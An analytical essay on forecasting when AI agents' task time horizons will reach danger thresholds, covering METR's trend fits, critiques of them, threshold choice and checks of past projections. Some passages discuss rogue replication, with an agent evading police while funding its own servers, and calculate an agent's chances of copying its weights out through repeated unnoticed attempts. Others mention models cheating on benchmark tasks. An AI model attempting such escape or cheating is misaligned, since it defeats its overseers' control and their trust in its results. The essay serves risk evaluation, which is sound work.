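ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could not be tested for with the available data. Stronger people finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks. The best models' horizons would then be underestimated, and true growth would be faster than measured. In the seven-model example, doubling the horizons of the four strongest models cuts the doubling time from 130 days to 110. Evaluations scheduled from the measured growth would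 therefore come too late, which is a good reason for METR to release the data that ErnestScribbler has asked for.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A straight-line fit treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

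METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for an AI by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relation. In the simpler of their two models, the probability p that an AI succeeds on a task of human time t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

The number α is the AI's ability, and β is the same for all AIs. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It may curve but never decreases, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. METR assumes the special case in which f is a straight line.

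The fitted f is nearly straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

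Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the AIs' success on the rest, repeating this five times. Both models were more accurate on all 12 measures than a variant of METR's curve that METR had found to predict better than its standard one. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate lies outside METR's published confidence interval. For most individual AIs, the gain in accuracy is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for an improvement comes from all the AIs combined.

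The second model also corrects for repeated runs, which add little information once an AI has tried a task a few times. If an AI's runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

The bend in f has a direct effect on the doubling time. At the 50% horizon h, the two sides of the formula are zero, so f(log₂ h) = α/β. It follows that

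doublings per month = (monthly growth of α/β) / (slope of f at the current horizon).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α/β grows by 0.25 per month. The horizon then doubles every four months where f has a slope of 1, every month where the slope is 0.25, and every eight months where the slope is 2. The horizon's growth can therefore speed up or slow down while the AIs' ability improves at a constant rate.

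This mostly doesn't undermine METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which METR found without using release dates to fit any AI's curve. They also put the abilities from their second model on METR's scale and found them almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's horizons match these abilities more closely than they match the corrected horizons. Apparently the flat stretch is short enough that forcing a straight line through it still ranks and spaces the AIs well. The flat stretch also can't explain the faster growth since 2024, because the abilities show nearly the same pattern as METR's points.

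The old models' horizons in hours and minutes remain doubtful. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both fall in the flat stretch, where a small change in measured success changes the horizon a lot. GPT-4 is the first point in the fit since 2023, and GPT-4o is the first in the fit since 2024. METR's interval for GPT-4o on TH1.1 is 3 to 10 minutes. If GPT-4o's horizon were 10 minutes instead of 5, the doubling time in the five-model example would be 107 days instead of 90.

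Long tasks pose the larger problem for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f, which relates difficulty to human time, should remain straight beyond the longest tasks in the current data, which take people about 30 hours. If tasks of one week and one month turn out to be almost equally hard for an AI, the horizon will pass from one to the other very quickly. If difficulty rises steeply after a week, the horizon will appear to stall even while the models keep improving. An evaluator cannot foresee either case from a straight line fitted to shorter tasks, but can detect it from results on longer tasks by plotting difficulty against human time before fitting a new line.

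### A different definition gives a different rate

The doubling time also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task that a model completes more reliably than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Most of the difference could be a matter of geometry. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so their success rate has its own falling curve, and the new horizon is the point where the model's curve crosses it. Let β and h be the steepness and the 50% horizon of the model's curve, and let βₚ and hₚ be those of the people's. The curves cross at the task length t where

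log₂ t = (β × log₂ h − βₚ × log₂ hₚ) / (β − βₚ).

If β is 0.6 and βₚ is 0.4, each doubling of h moves the crossing by 0.6/0.2, or three doublings. Because the two curves fall at similar rates, a small improvement in one moves the crossing far to the right. For the same reason, the crossing is very sensitive to errors in the human success rate.

The current horizon, the danger threshold and the doubling time all have to use the same definition of horizon. Comparing AI with people is a sensible way to estimate when it could replace them, but an evaluator can't use the 1.9-month doubling time from that comparison to project towards a danger threshold stated as a 50% horizon.

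### Other kinds of task

METR's method requires the time a task takes humans to be a good predictor of whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is for METR's software tasks, except those that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. It can be a much worse predictor for other kinds of tasks. They cite METR's own finding that human time and AI success had little correlation on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant work.

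*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a similar problem with tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its ordinary screen and controls. Two people timed each task to estimate how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, as were 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Difficulty for people therefore matters, but agents still failed nearly half of the easy tasks most of the time or close to it. Short, routine tasks were hard when they required quick reactions to what appeared on the screen, or checking information in several forms such as text and images.

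When the time a task takes humans poorly predicts whether an agent will succeed, the success curve is shallow and the doubling time becomes unstable. On a METR-style curve with a steepness of 0.6, raising the agent's log-odds of success by 0.6 adds one doubling to the horizon, while the same improvement adds four doublings if the steepness is 0.15. A very short doubling time on a benchmark with a shallow curve may mean only that task length is a poor measure of difficulty for that benchmark.

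Cybersecurity tasks are closer to METR's and matter more for some dangers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a separate horizon for them. It first estimated a doubling time of 8 months and later shortened that to 4.7 months, but newer models then rose above even the faster trend. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

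A critic of METR's graph, quoted in Transformer, argues that similar growth in several domains does not confirm the trend, because the other benchmarks share many of the graph's faults. Their makers often guessed how long the tasks take humans, the tasks are about as unrealistic as METR's, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. The objection is strongest against treating agreement between benchmarks as evidence about ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart. The shared faults matter less for the narrower claim that agents are getting better at software work that can be checked, because developers' training produces a real ability there even if it also inflates the score.

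An evaluator should therefore use the growth rate of the time horizon on the kind of work that would make the danger possible. METR's suite is the closest match for AI research automation because it consists largely of software engineering and machine learning tasks, though it leaves out much of the judgement that research requires. Rogue replication needs a wider mix of abilities. Cyber horizons are relevant to copying out model weights and running on other people's computers, while obtaining money or an account may depend more on using websites made for people. If an agent needs all of these abilities, it can replicate only once the slowest to develop is good enough. A forecast from the fastest-growing horizon then gives the earliest plausible date, and a central estimate requires measuring the slower abilities too.

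## Choosing the horizon at which danger would begin

The threshold horizon, the time horizon at which evaluators judge that a particular danger becomes possible, is the least certain input to a forecast. Evaluators can measure the current horizon, at least roughly, and estimate its doubling time from a series of models. But they have no past case of rogue replication or a tenfold research speed-up from which to measure the threshold, so they have to argue for a figure.

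The argument can fail in several places. An agent that completes 20-hour benchmark tasks may fail at 20-hour tasks in a real research team. If it succeeds, people may still have to check its work. Even if no one needs to check it, the research may have to wait for computing power or for somebody to decide what to try next. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. He gives the example of programming, where he says AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and that work would remain a bottleneck.

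The horizon scale doesn't indicate where danger would begin either. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 hours might add almost no danger, and doubling it again might add most of it.

### METR's argument that 20 hours is too short

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and expected most other projections to stay below 20 hours. It then argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak for AI research automation or rogue replication. The 20-hour figure therefore comes from the forecast and is not METR's estimate of where danger begins. METR placed both thresholds above 20 hours but did not say how far above.

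METR first reasoned that such an agent would still fail at least half the time on jobs like rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails. It expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so the agent would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long jobs such as building an expert player for a new board game.

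It then accounted for the difference between agents' performance on benchmarks and in the real world. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's study of early 2025, experienced open-source programmers gained little or nothing from AI even on short tasks, although the best agents already had horizons of about an hour.

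METR defines AI research automation as a more than tenfold speed-up of researchers. Reading, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight.

A simple formula shows how strict that requirement is. Let f be the share of the work that people hand to agents, and r the time they spend reviewing it, as a fraction of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. If the agents' own running time holds nobody up, the speed-up is

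S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f × r).

| Share handed to agents | No review | Review takes 10% | Review takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 3.3 |

A team can achieve a tenfold speed-up with review at 10% only if it hands over everything, and it can't achieve one with review at 30%.

This is a good argument as long as people do the reviewing. If a developer lets one AI check another's code, r can fall a long way without any change in the time horizon. METR's definition also covers any other route to a rapid intelligence explosion, and the premise about review has little bearing on those.

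METR judged the risk of rogue replication by the conditions an agent would face. The agent would have to hide from police and fraud-prevention teams while earning money and keeping its computers running. METR thought this would take far more complex and reliable work than its benchmark tasks require, and that success was very unlikely because agents usually perform worse outside benchmarks.

Horizons have since reached the figure. In early 2026, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon already included 20 hours. Faisal reported that by November the best models had horizons of about a work week. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours.

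An evaluator can therefore no longer rule out either danger by citing the 2025 argument. This does not show that either danger has arrived, because METR said only that agents with time horizons below 20 hours were safe in these respects. The evaluator now needs either a new argument for a higher figure or direct evidence of how much agents speed up research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a little evidence of how much agents increase researchers' output. It describes a survey that asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. A tenfold gain would correspond to giving up 90% of the team. Only 101 people took part, and they may misjudge what a smaller team could do,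 but the gain implied by their median answer is far below tenfold.

### Thresholds stated in speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

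METR's tenfold figure refers to how fast researchers work, while Anthropic's twofold figure refers to how fast the AI improves, which also depends on computing power for experiments, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose, for illustration, that progress grows with the square root of researchers' output when computing power is fixed. Doubling the rate of progress would then take a fourfold gain in output, and METR's tenfold gain would speed up progress 3.2 times. With review at 10%, agents would have to do 83% of the work to produce the fourfold gain. If progress instead rose in proportion to output, 56% would be enough to double it.

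No fixed horizon corresponds to Anthropic's threshold. A company with 20-hour agents and excellent automatic tests might cross it before a company with 40-hour agents whose work people have to read line by line. A threshold based on the speed of progress is closer to what people fear, which is a good reason for a developer to adopt it. But it is hard to schedule evaluations around, because a faster pace shows up only after months of results, and someone then has to work out how much of it AI caused. Even insiders can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

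OpenAI, which has its own standard, judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The same time horizon can therefore exceed one organisation's threshold and fall short of another's, so a forecast of "AI research automation" means little unless the forecaster says whose definition it uses.

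### How agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI also estimated how often its coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates are much lower than a benchmark horizon would suggest. On a METR-style curve with a steepness of 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on about 91% of three-hour tasks and 84% of six-hour tasks.

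The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents that monitor training runs well save researchers time, but a developer can't automate its research with agents that usually fail to write the inference code it depends on.

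Success is also hard to judge in office work. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix. OpenAI's September figures left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November update, so a success in one set of figures may not count as a success in the other.

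In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Naam converts such data into 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart for a single period. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, or about 8.8 and 6.2 hours.

Those longer horizons are estimates rather than METR measurements. They come from a rule of thumb that relates the horizon to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. The rule could be wrong for newer models, which would explain some of the gap but hardly all of it, because METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, is already four hours, or 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

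Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures that the agents did not cause. Researchers sometimes hand over ambiguous or impossible tasks, and sometimes the tools break. If a share u of tasks is impossible for such reasons, the agents' success rate on the rest is the observed rate divided by 1 − u.

The October figures allow an estimate of how much this matters. If the two groups of tasks are taken to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, METR's curve through success rates of 46% and 35% has a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The agreement with Naam's figure is partly luck, because his includes the adjustment. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the horizons would rise to 3.0 hours and 26 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to a few bad tasks, but no plausible share of them would raise it from minutes to a working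 day. The adjustment also favours the agents, so it can't explain the gap.

It matters more whose working speed these hours reflect. METR's human times are those of a capable newcomer, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the pace of its own researchers, this difference could account for as much as a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap, leaving a real shortfall of as little as 3.3-fold. Naam correctly argues that the gap exceeds this tenfold allowance, but closing a 3.3-fold gap takes only 1.7 doublings, compared with about 5 for a 33-fold gap.

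### Whether the gap is growing

According to Naam, who works with 80% horizons, the gap between benchmark and real horizons widens every month. The same two-point fit, applied to March as well, gives a rough test:

| Real tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

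The benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Over the seven months from March to October, the gap at 80% would have grown by a factor of 2.4. The gap at 50% would have grown by a factor of about 1.5, using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

Naam's claim therefore holds up at the 80% success rate he chose but is much weaker at 50%. The 80% result is also less reliable, because it depends on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The fitted curve became flatter between March and October, and a flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon even when agents have improved on both the short and the long tasks.

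A change in the tasks could also flatten the curve. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents a different mix of work as the models got better, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if researchers now delegate harder jobs, and less if researchers have learned to delegate the jobs that agents are good at. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

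A constant gap between benchmark and real-world horizons is much less reassuring than it looks. If real horizons are always shorter by the same factor, the benchmark horizon has to exceed the threshold by that factor before agents reach the threshold in real work. A factor of 33 adds 5 doublings, or 20 months at 4 months per doubling. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold difference is only 7 doublings.

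A growing gap matters far more, because the time horizon on real work then doubles more slowly. For a threshold of 40 hours of real work, agents with a 2.2-hour horizon at 50% success need 4.2 more doublings, which take 17 months at 4 months per doubling and 21 months at 5. At 80% success, agents with a 16-minute horizon need 7.2 doublings, which take 29 months at 4 months per doubling and more than 11 years at 19. The 11-year figure is not a sound basis for planning, given how the 19-month doubling time came about, but the comparison shows why resolving the dispute calls for better data than two groups of tasks at one company.

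The delay also applies only to a threshold that requires agents to do whole projects. Developers can work much faster before agents reach that threshold. In the speed-up table, a team works 1.8 times as fast if it hands half its work to agents and reviews that half in a tenth of the time it would have taken to do it. A forecast of full automation therefore doesn't help an evaluator who is watching for Anthropic's twofold threshold.

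### Judgement and realism

Epoch AI asked why AI systems with hour-long horizons had not automated more hour-long work. For example, most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write them. Epoch AI conceded that people may underuse existing systems, but attributed the lack of automation mostly to the limits of what the systems can do.

Witkin objects to METR's graph on similar grounds. He thinks the tasks behind it are too unrealistic to support its admirers' view that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Lee explains that tasks in a workplace, unlike these, are connected to other tasks and often involve other people. The goal can change halfway through, it may be unclear what needs doing, and people can disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well. Adding longer tasks to a suite doesn't test any of this if each task still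 comes with complete instructions and an automatic score.

METR's judgement-heavy tasks of November 2026 partly answer the objection. Every model failed at designing a useful AI evaluation, which is a small piece of directing research because someone has to decide what is worth measuring and notice when a test would measure something else. A plausible reason this ability lags, relayed by Newsroom America, is the way models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tasks, was not surprised by the results and wants much more work of this kind.

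For full automation of AI research, it makes more sense to keep the horizon the same and add a separate condition for judgement, for example that experts find most of the agent's proposed experiments worth running. A longer horizon is the wrong way to allow for missing judgement, because an agent could reach a horizon of a thousand hours on well-specified software and still pick bad experiments.

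But research can speed up for a long time while people still supply the judgement. If choosing directions and assessing results takes a tenth of a researcher's time, agents that do everything else without review would speed up the work tenfold. OpenAI's specialists say the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

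Rogue replication needs a different second condition. An agent hiding on rented servers has to recover when a payment fails or a provider closes its account, all while people are looking for the agent. It has little need for good judgment about experiments.

### Whether to use the 50% or the 80% horizon

A threshold also needs a success rate. Marcus calls 50% a low bar and points out that without data on task horizons at 95% or 99% success, nobody knows whether they will keep rising. His case is strong for work that people don't review. On a task with ten successive steps, an agent that gets each step right 50% of the time almost never completes all ten. At 80% per step it completes them in about 11% of attempts, and at 98% in 82%.

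A lower success rate can be enough when checking is quick, because the agent can try again. Suppose attempts succeed independently with probability p, and reviewing each one takes a fraction r of the time the job would have taken. A success then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the maximum speed-up is p/r. If review takes 10% of the job's time, the limit is 5 at a 50% success rate and 8 at 80%. In practice retries help less, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

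Some kinds of harm require only one success. If an agent had a 5% chance of copying its weights to an outside computer and could make 50 independent attempts without anyone noticing, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a 50% horizon would understate the danger in that case. If the first failure raised the alarm, the agent's chance would stay at 5%, and an 80% or 90% horizon would be closer to matching the reliability it would need.

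The success rate should therefore depend on the danger being evaluated. It should be high where errors go unchecked or a failure would expose the agent, and lower where failures have little consequence. An evaluator can't safely convert a horizon at one success rate to another afterwards. METR expected the 80% horizon to be a quarter of the 50% horizon, but on OpenAI's real tasks the fitted curves give a ratio between the two of about 4 in March and 8 in October. A threshold of 40 hours at 80% success could thus correspond to 160 or 320 hours at 50%. Measuring both horizons avoids the conversion, provided each is compared only with a threshold stated at the same success rate.

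### Stating the threshold as a range

A single threshold horizon hides all these choices, so an evaluator should give two. The lower is the horizon at which the evaluator can no longer defend the claim that a model lacks the dangerous capability, and the upper is the horizon at which it would be surprising if the model still lacked it. Both should use the same success rate, the same kind of task, and human times measured on the same sort of person.

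Suppose an evaluator decides that AI research automation would require agents to complete 80-hour research tasks half the time. If benchmark tasks are as hard as real ones, the threshold is 80 hours on the benchmark. At OpenAI, however, the benchmark horizon is 40 hours and the horizon on real tasks is 2.2 hours, a difference of a factor of 18. If that gap persists, the threshold is 1,440 hours on the benchmark. The current benchmark horizon of 40 hours is 1 doubling from the lower threshold and 5.2 from the higher one, or 4 and 21 months at 4 months per doubling. The midpoint between the thresholds on a logarithmic scale is about 340 hours, which is 12 months away.

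The 80 hours in this example is a guess, and other evaluators would choose differently. Stating it separately from the factor of 18 at least lets them see which of the two they disagree about. They can then use new data on real tasks to narrow the range without reconsidering what the danger requires.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what happens when the measured horizon reaches the lower end of the range. Measured horizons went from far below METR's 20-hour figure to above it within about a year. A workable rule is to treat the danger as possible from that point on and to raise the lower end only on direct evidence, such as a controlled measurement of how much the agents speed up researchers or a realistic test of replication that the agents fail.

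## Projecting the crossing date and checking past projections

Once an evaluator has chosen a threshold horizon, projecting the date on which models will reach it takes one more input, the internal lead. This is how far a developer's unreleased models run ahead of the released model that the evaluator measured, in months. With an internal lead L, the earlier formula for the wait until a horizon h reaches a threshold H, at a doubling time d, becomes

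T = d × log₂(H / h) − L.

T starts on the measured model's release date, because the trend line plots each horizon at its model's release date. METR often publishes a horizon weeks or months after the release, so an evaluator who counts from the publication date will expect the crossing too late by the length of that delay.

### A worked example from February 2026

In this illustration, an evaluator makes the projection just after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. The threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues chose for their own forecast for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most experts on month-long tasks would also surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when a new employee starts to be useful.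 Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system with this horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm, but they did not derive the figure from any particular danger.

Growing from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The table shows the months to the crossing, before subtracting any internal lead, for three of METR's published doubling times. The outer columns start from the two ends of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

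| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 14.4 | 11.0 | 3.9 |
| 3.6 months | 17.9 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| 7 months | 34.8 | 26.6 | 9.4 |

In the middle column, the crossing falls in January 2027, late March 2027 or April 2028. The most extreme combinations give June 2026 and the end of 2028. All nine dates are compatible with something METR had published, so a single date without a range would have given the evaluator very little information.

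An internal lead of two months brings every date forward by two months. A lead of six months, about the time OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before releasing it, would make the 3.9 months in the top right corner negative, meaning that the developer would already have had a model past the threshold when it released the weaker one.

Outsiders can rarely measure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, but the lead can matter a good deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential data on models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR estimated 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. A projection based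 only on released models can therefore start from too low a level and use an outdated growth rate.

### The same calculation from November 2026

Faisal reported a work-week horizon for November. If a work week is again taken as 40 hours, reaching a working-month horizon requires 2.1 more doublings, which would take 6.0, 7.4 or 14.4 months at the three doubling times.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the models with this horizon, came out in September 2026. Counting from then, the crossing falls in March, April or November 2027, depending on the growth rate. At the middle rate, the date is only about three weeks later than in the February calculation, mid-April instead of late March. At the slowest rate, one doubling every seven months, the date is more than five months earlier than in that calculation, because the horizon grew much faster than that rate assumes.

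The close agreement at the middle rate may be partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks in between. If the human times were systematically off by a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, the new date would still move more than four months earlier or later.

METR published its results on 20 November, and an evaluator who counts 7.4 months from that day expects the crossing in July 2027. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra instead puts the crossing in mid-April 2027, less than five months after publication, and a two-month internal lead shortens that to less than three months.

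### Which error matters when

Kwa and colleagues compared the effects of errors in the growth rate and in the measured horizon, starting much further from the threshold. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach that threshold in 4.8 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the crossing would come 4.8 years later than projected. If the true horizon were half the measured one, the crossing would be delayed by only one doubling, or 0.6 years.

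With n doublings left, doubling the doubling time d adds n × d to the waiting time, while halving the current horizon h adds only d. Overestimating d by a factor of two therefore delays the projected date n times as much as underestimating h by the same factor. When less than one doubling remains, the error in h has the larger effect.

In practice the level starts to matter more much earlier, because it is so much harder to measure. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, spans a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the crossing date (the typical size of its error) is roughly

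σ_T = √(d² × σ_h² + n² × σ_d²),

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the current horizon in doublings, and σ_d that of the doubling time in months. A 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide, so σ_h is about 0.93 doublings and σ_d about 0.45 months. With 3.8 doublings left and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the error in the level contributes 4.0 months and the error in the growth rate 1.7, for a total of 4.4 months. The two contributions would be equal at about nine doublings.

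This calculation treats METR's interval for the level as symmetric, but its upper half is about twice as long as its lower half. An early crossing is therefore more likely than the formula implies.

The calculation also leaves out the dispute over which doubling time to use. In the middle column of the table, using 7 months instead of 2.9 delays the crossing by 15.6 months. By comparison, moving from one end of the level's interval to the other, at 3.6 months per doubling, shifts it by 13 months. By November, about two doublings were left, and the choice between the same two doubling times shifted the crossing by only eight and a half months.

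An error in the threshold has the same effect as an error in the current horizon, because the formula depends only on the ratio between them. The range of 80 to 1,440 hours in the earlier example covers 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. In February 2026, better evidence about how much agents speed up real research would have narrowed the forecast about as much as determining the growth rate.

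The errors in the level and the growth rate are related because the newest model's horizon is both the starting point of the projection and the last point on the trend line. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was half the 320 minutes that METR measured. Starting from the lower figure delays the projected crossing of 167 hours by 4.3 months. In the seven-model fit used earlier to estimate the doubling time, the lower figure also flattens the line, which raises the doubling time from 4.3 to 4.6 months and the total delay to 6.1 months. Overestimating the newest horizon therefore makes the forecast too early through both the level and the growth rate, and underestimating it has the opposite effect.

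### METR's six-month upper bound

METR took this connection into account when it calculated the six-month upper bound for OpenAI's models in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR started with the hierarchical bootstrap that it also uses for confidence intervals. From each resampled set of results, it estimated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models over the past years. It then projected that horizon forward at that growth rate. A sample in which the newest model did unusually well could therefore also produce a faster growth rate.

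METR also moved the starting date back by 60 days, the internal lead in the formula, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use that long before the release. METR chose this figure before OpenAI had told it anything about this. METR says confidential information it received later supported its final bound, but outsiders cannot check that.

For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, the figure METR used in its argument about 20-hour agents.

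This bound was pessimistic. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes by late April, seven months after the shifted start in late September, the horizon would have to double every 3.0 months from the model's measured 2 hours 42 minutes, or every 5.8 months from the top of its confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes. The bound allows for either fast growth or a high starting horizon, but not both at once. A horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes that doubled every three months would have reached about 29 hours, and such combinations were evidently too rare in the bootstrap to raise the 97.5th percentile that far.

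The 60-day shift accounts for a noticeable part of the bound. Without it, the first of these two scenarios would have reached 8.5 hours by late April, and the second 10.6 hours.

METR had good reason to state the projection in months. Its earlier assessment of GPT-5 had covered "incremental development", defined as improvement no greater than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR now considered that definition circular, because it limited the estimated risk from future models by assuming they would not improve much. A forecast for a calendar date can be checked against what happens.

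The bound held for OpenAI's released models. METR added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its tracker in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in April. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives GPT-5.2 a horizon of about 5.9 hours, and Aigazine, an online magazine, gives GPT-5.3-Codex about 6.5 hours. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith gives GPT-5.4 about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure. These sources are weak evidence for the exact numbers, but all three figures are less than half the bound, so only a very large error would change the conclusion.

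The bound was also meant to cover models in internal use, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol a harder test. METR evaluated it on 26 June, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours when cheating counts as failure, the rule METR had used in November. If OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, its horizon in late April was not far below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. Estimates that treat cheating more leniently would exceed the bound, so whether the projection held depends on applying the same scoring rule as in November.

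Other companies' models came closer to the bound or passed it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a confidence interval so wide that its true horizon was almost as likely to be above 13 hours 25 minutes as below. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its tracker in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

METR had projected only OpenAI's models, so this doesn't count as a failure of its method. But an evaluator who had applied the bound to the whole industry would have been too confident. Five days after the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. Starting the projection from that figure, with everything else the same, raises the bound for April to about 24 hours. An evaluator making a projection for the industry has to start from the best model of any developer and redo the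 projection when a stronger model comes out.

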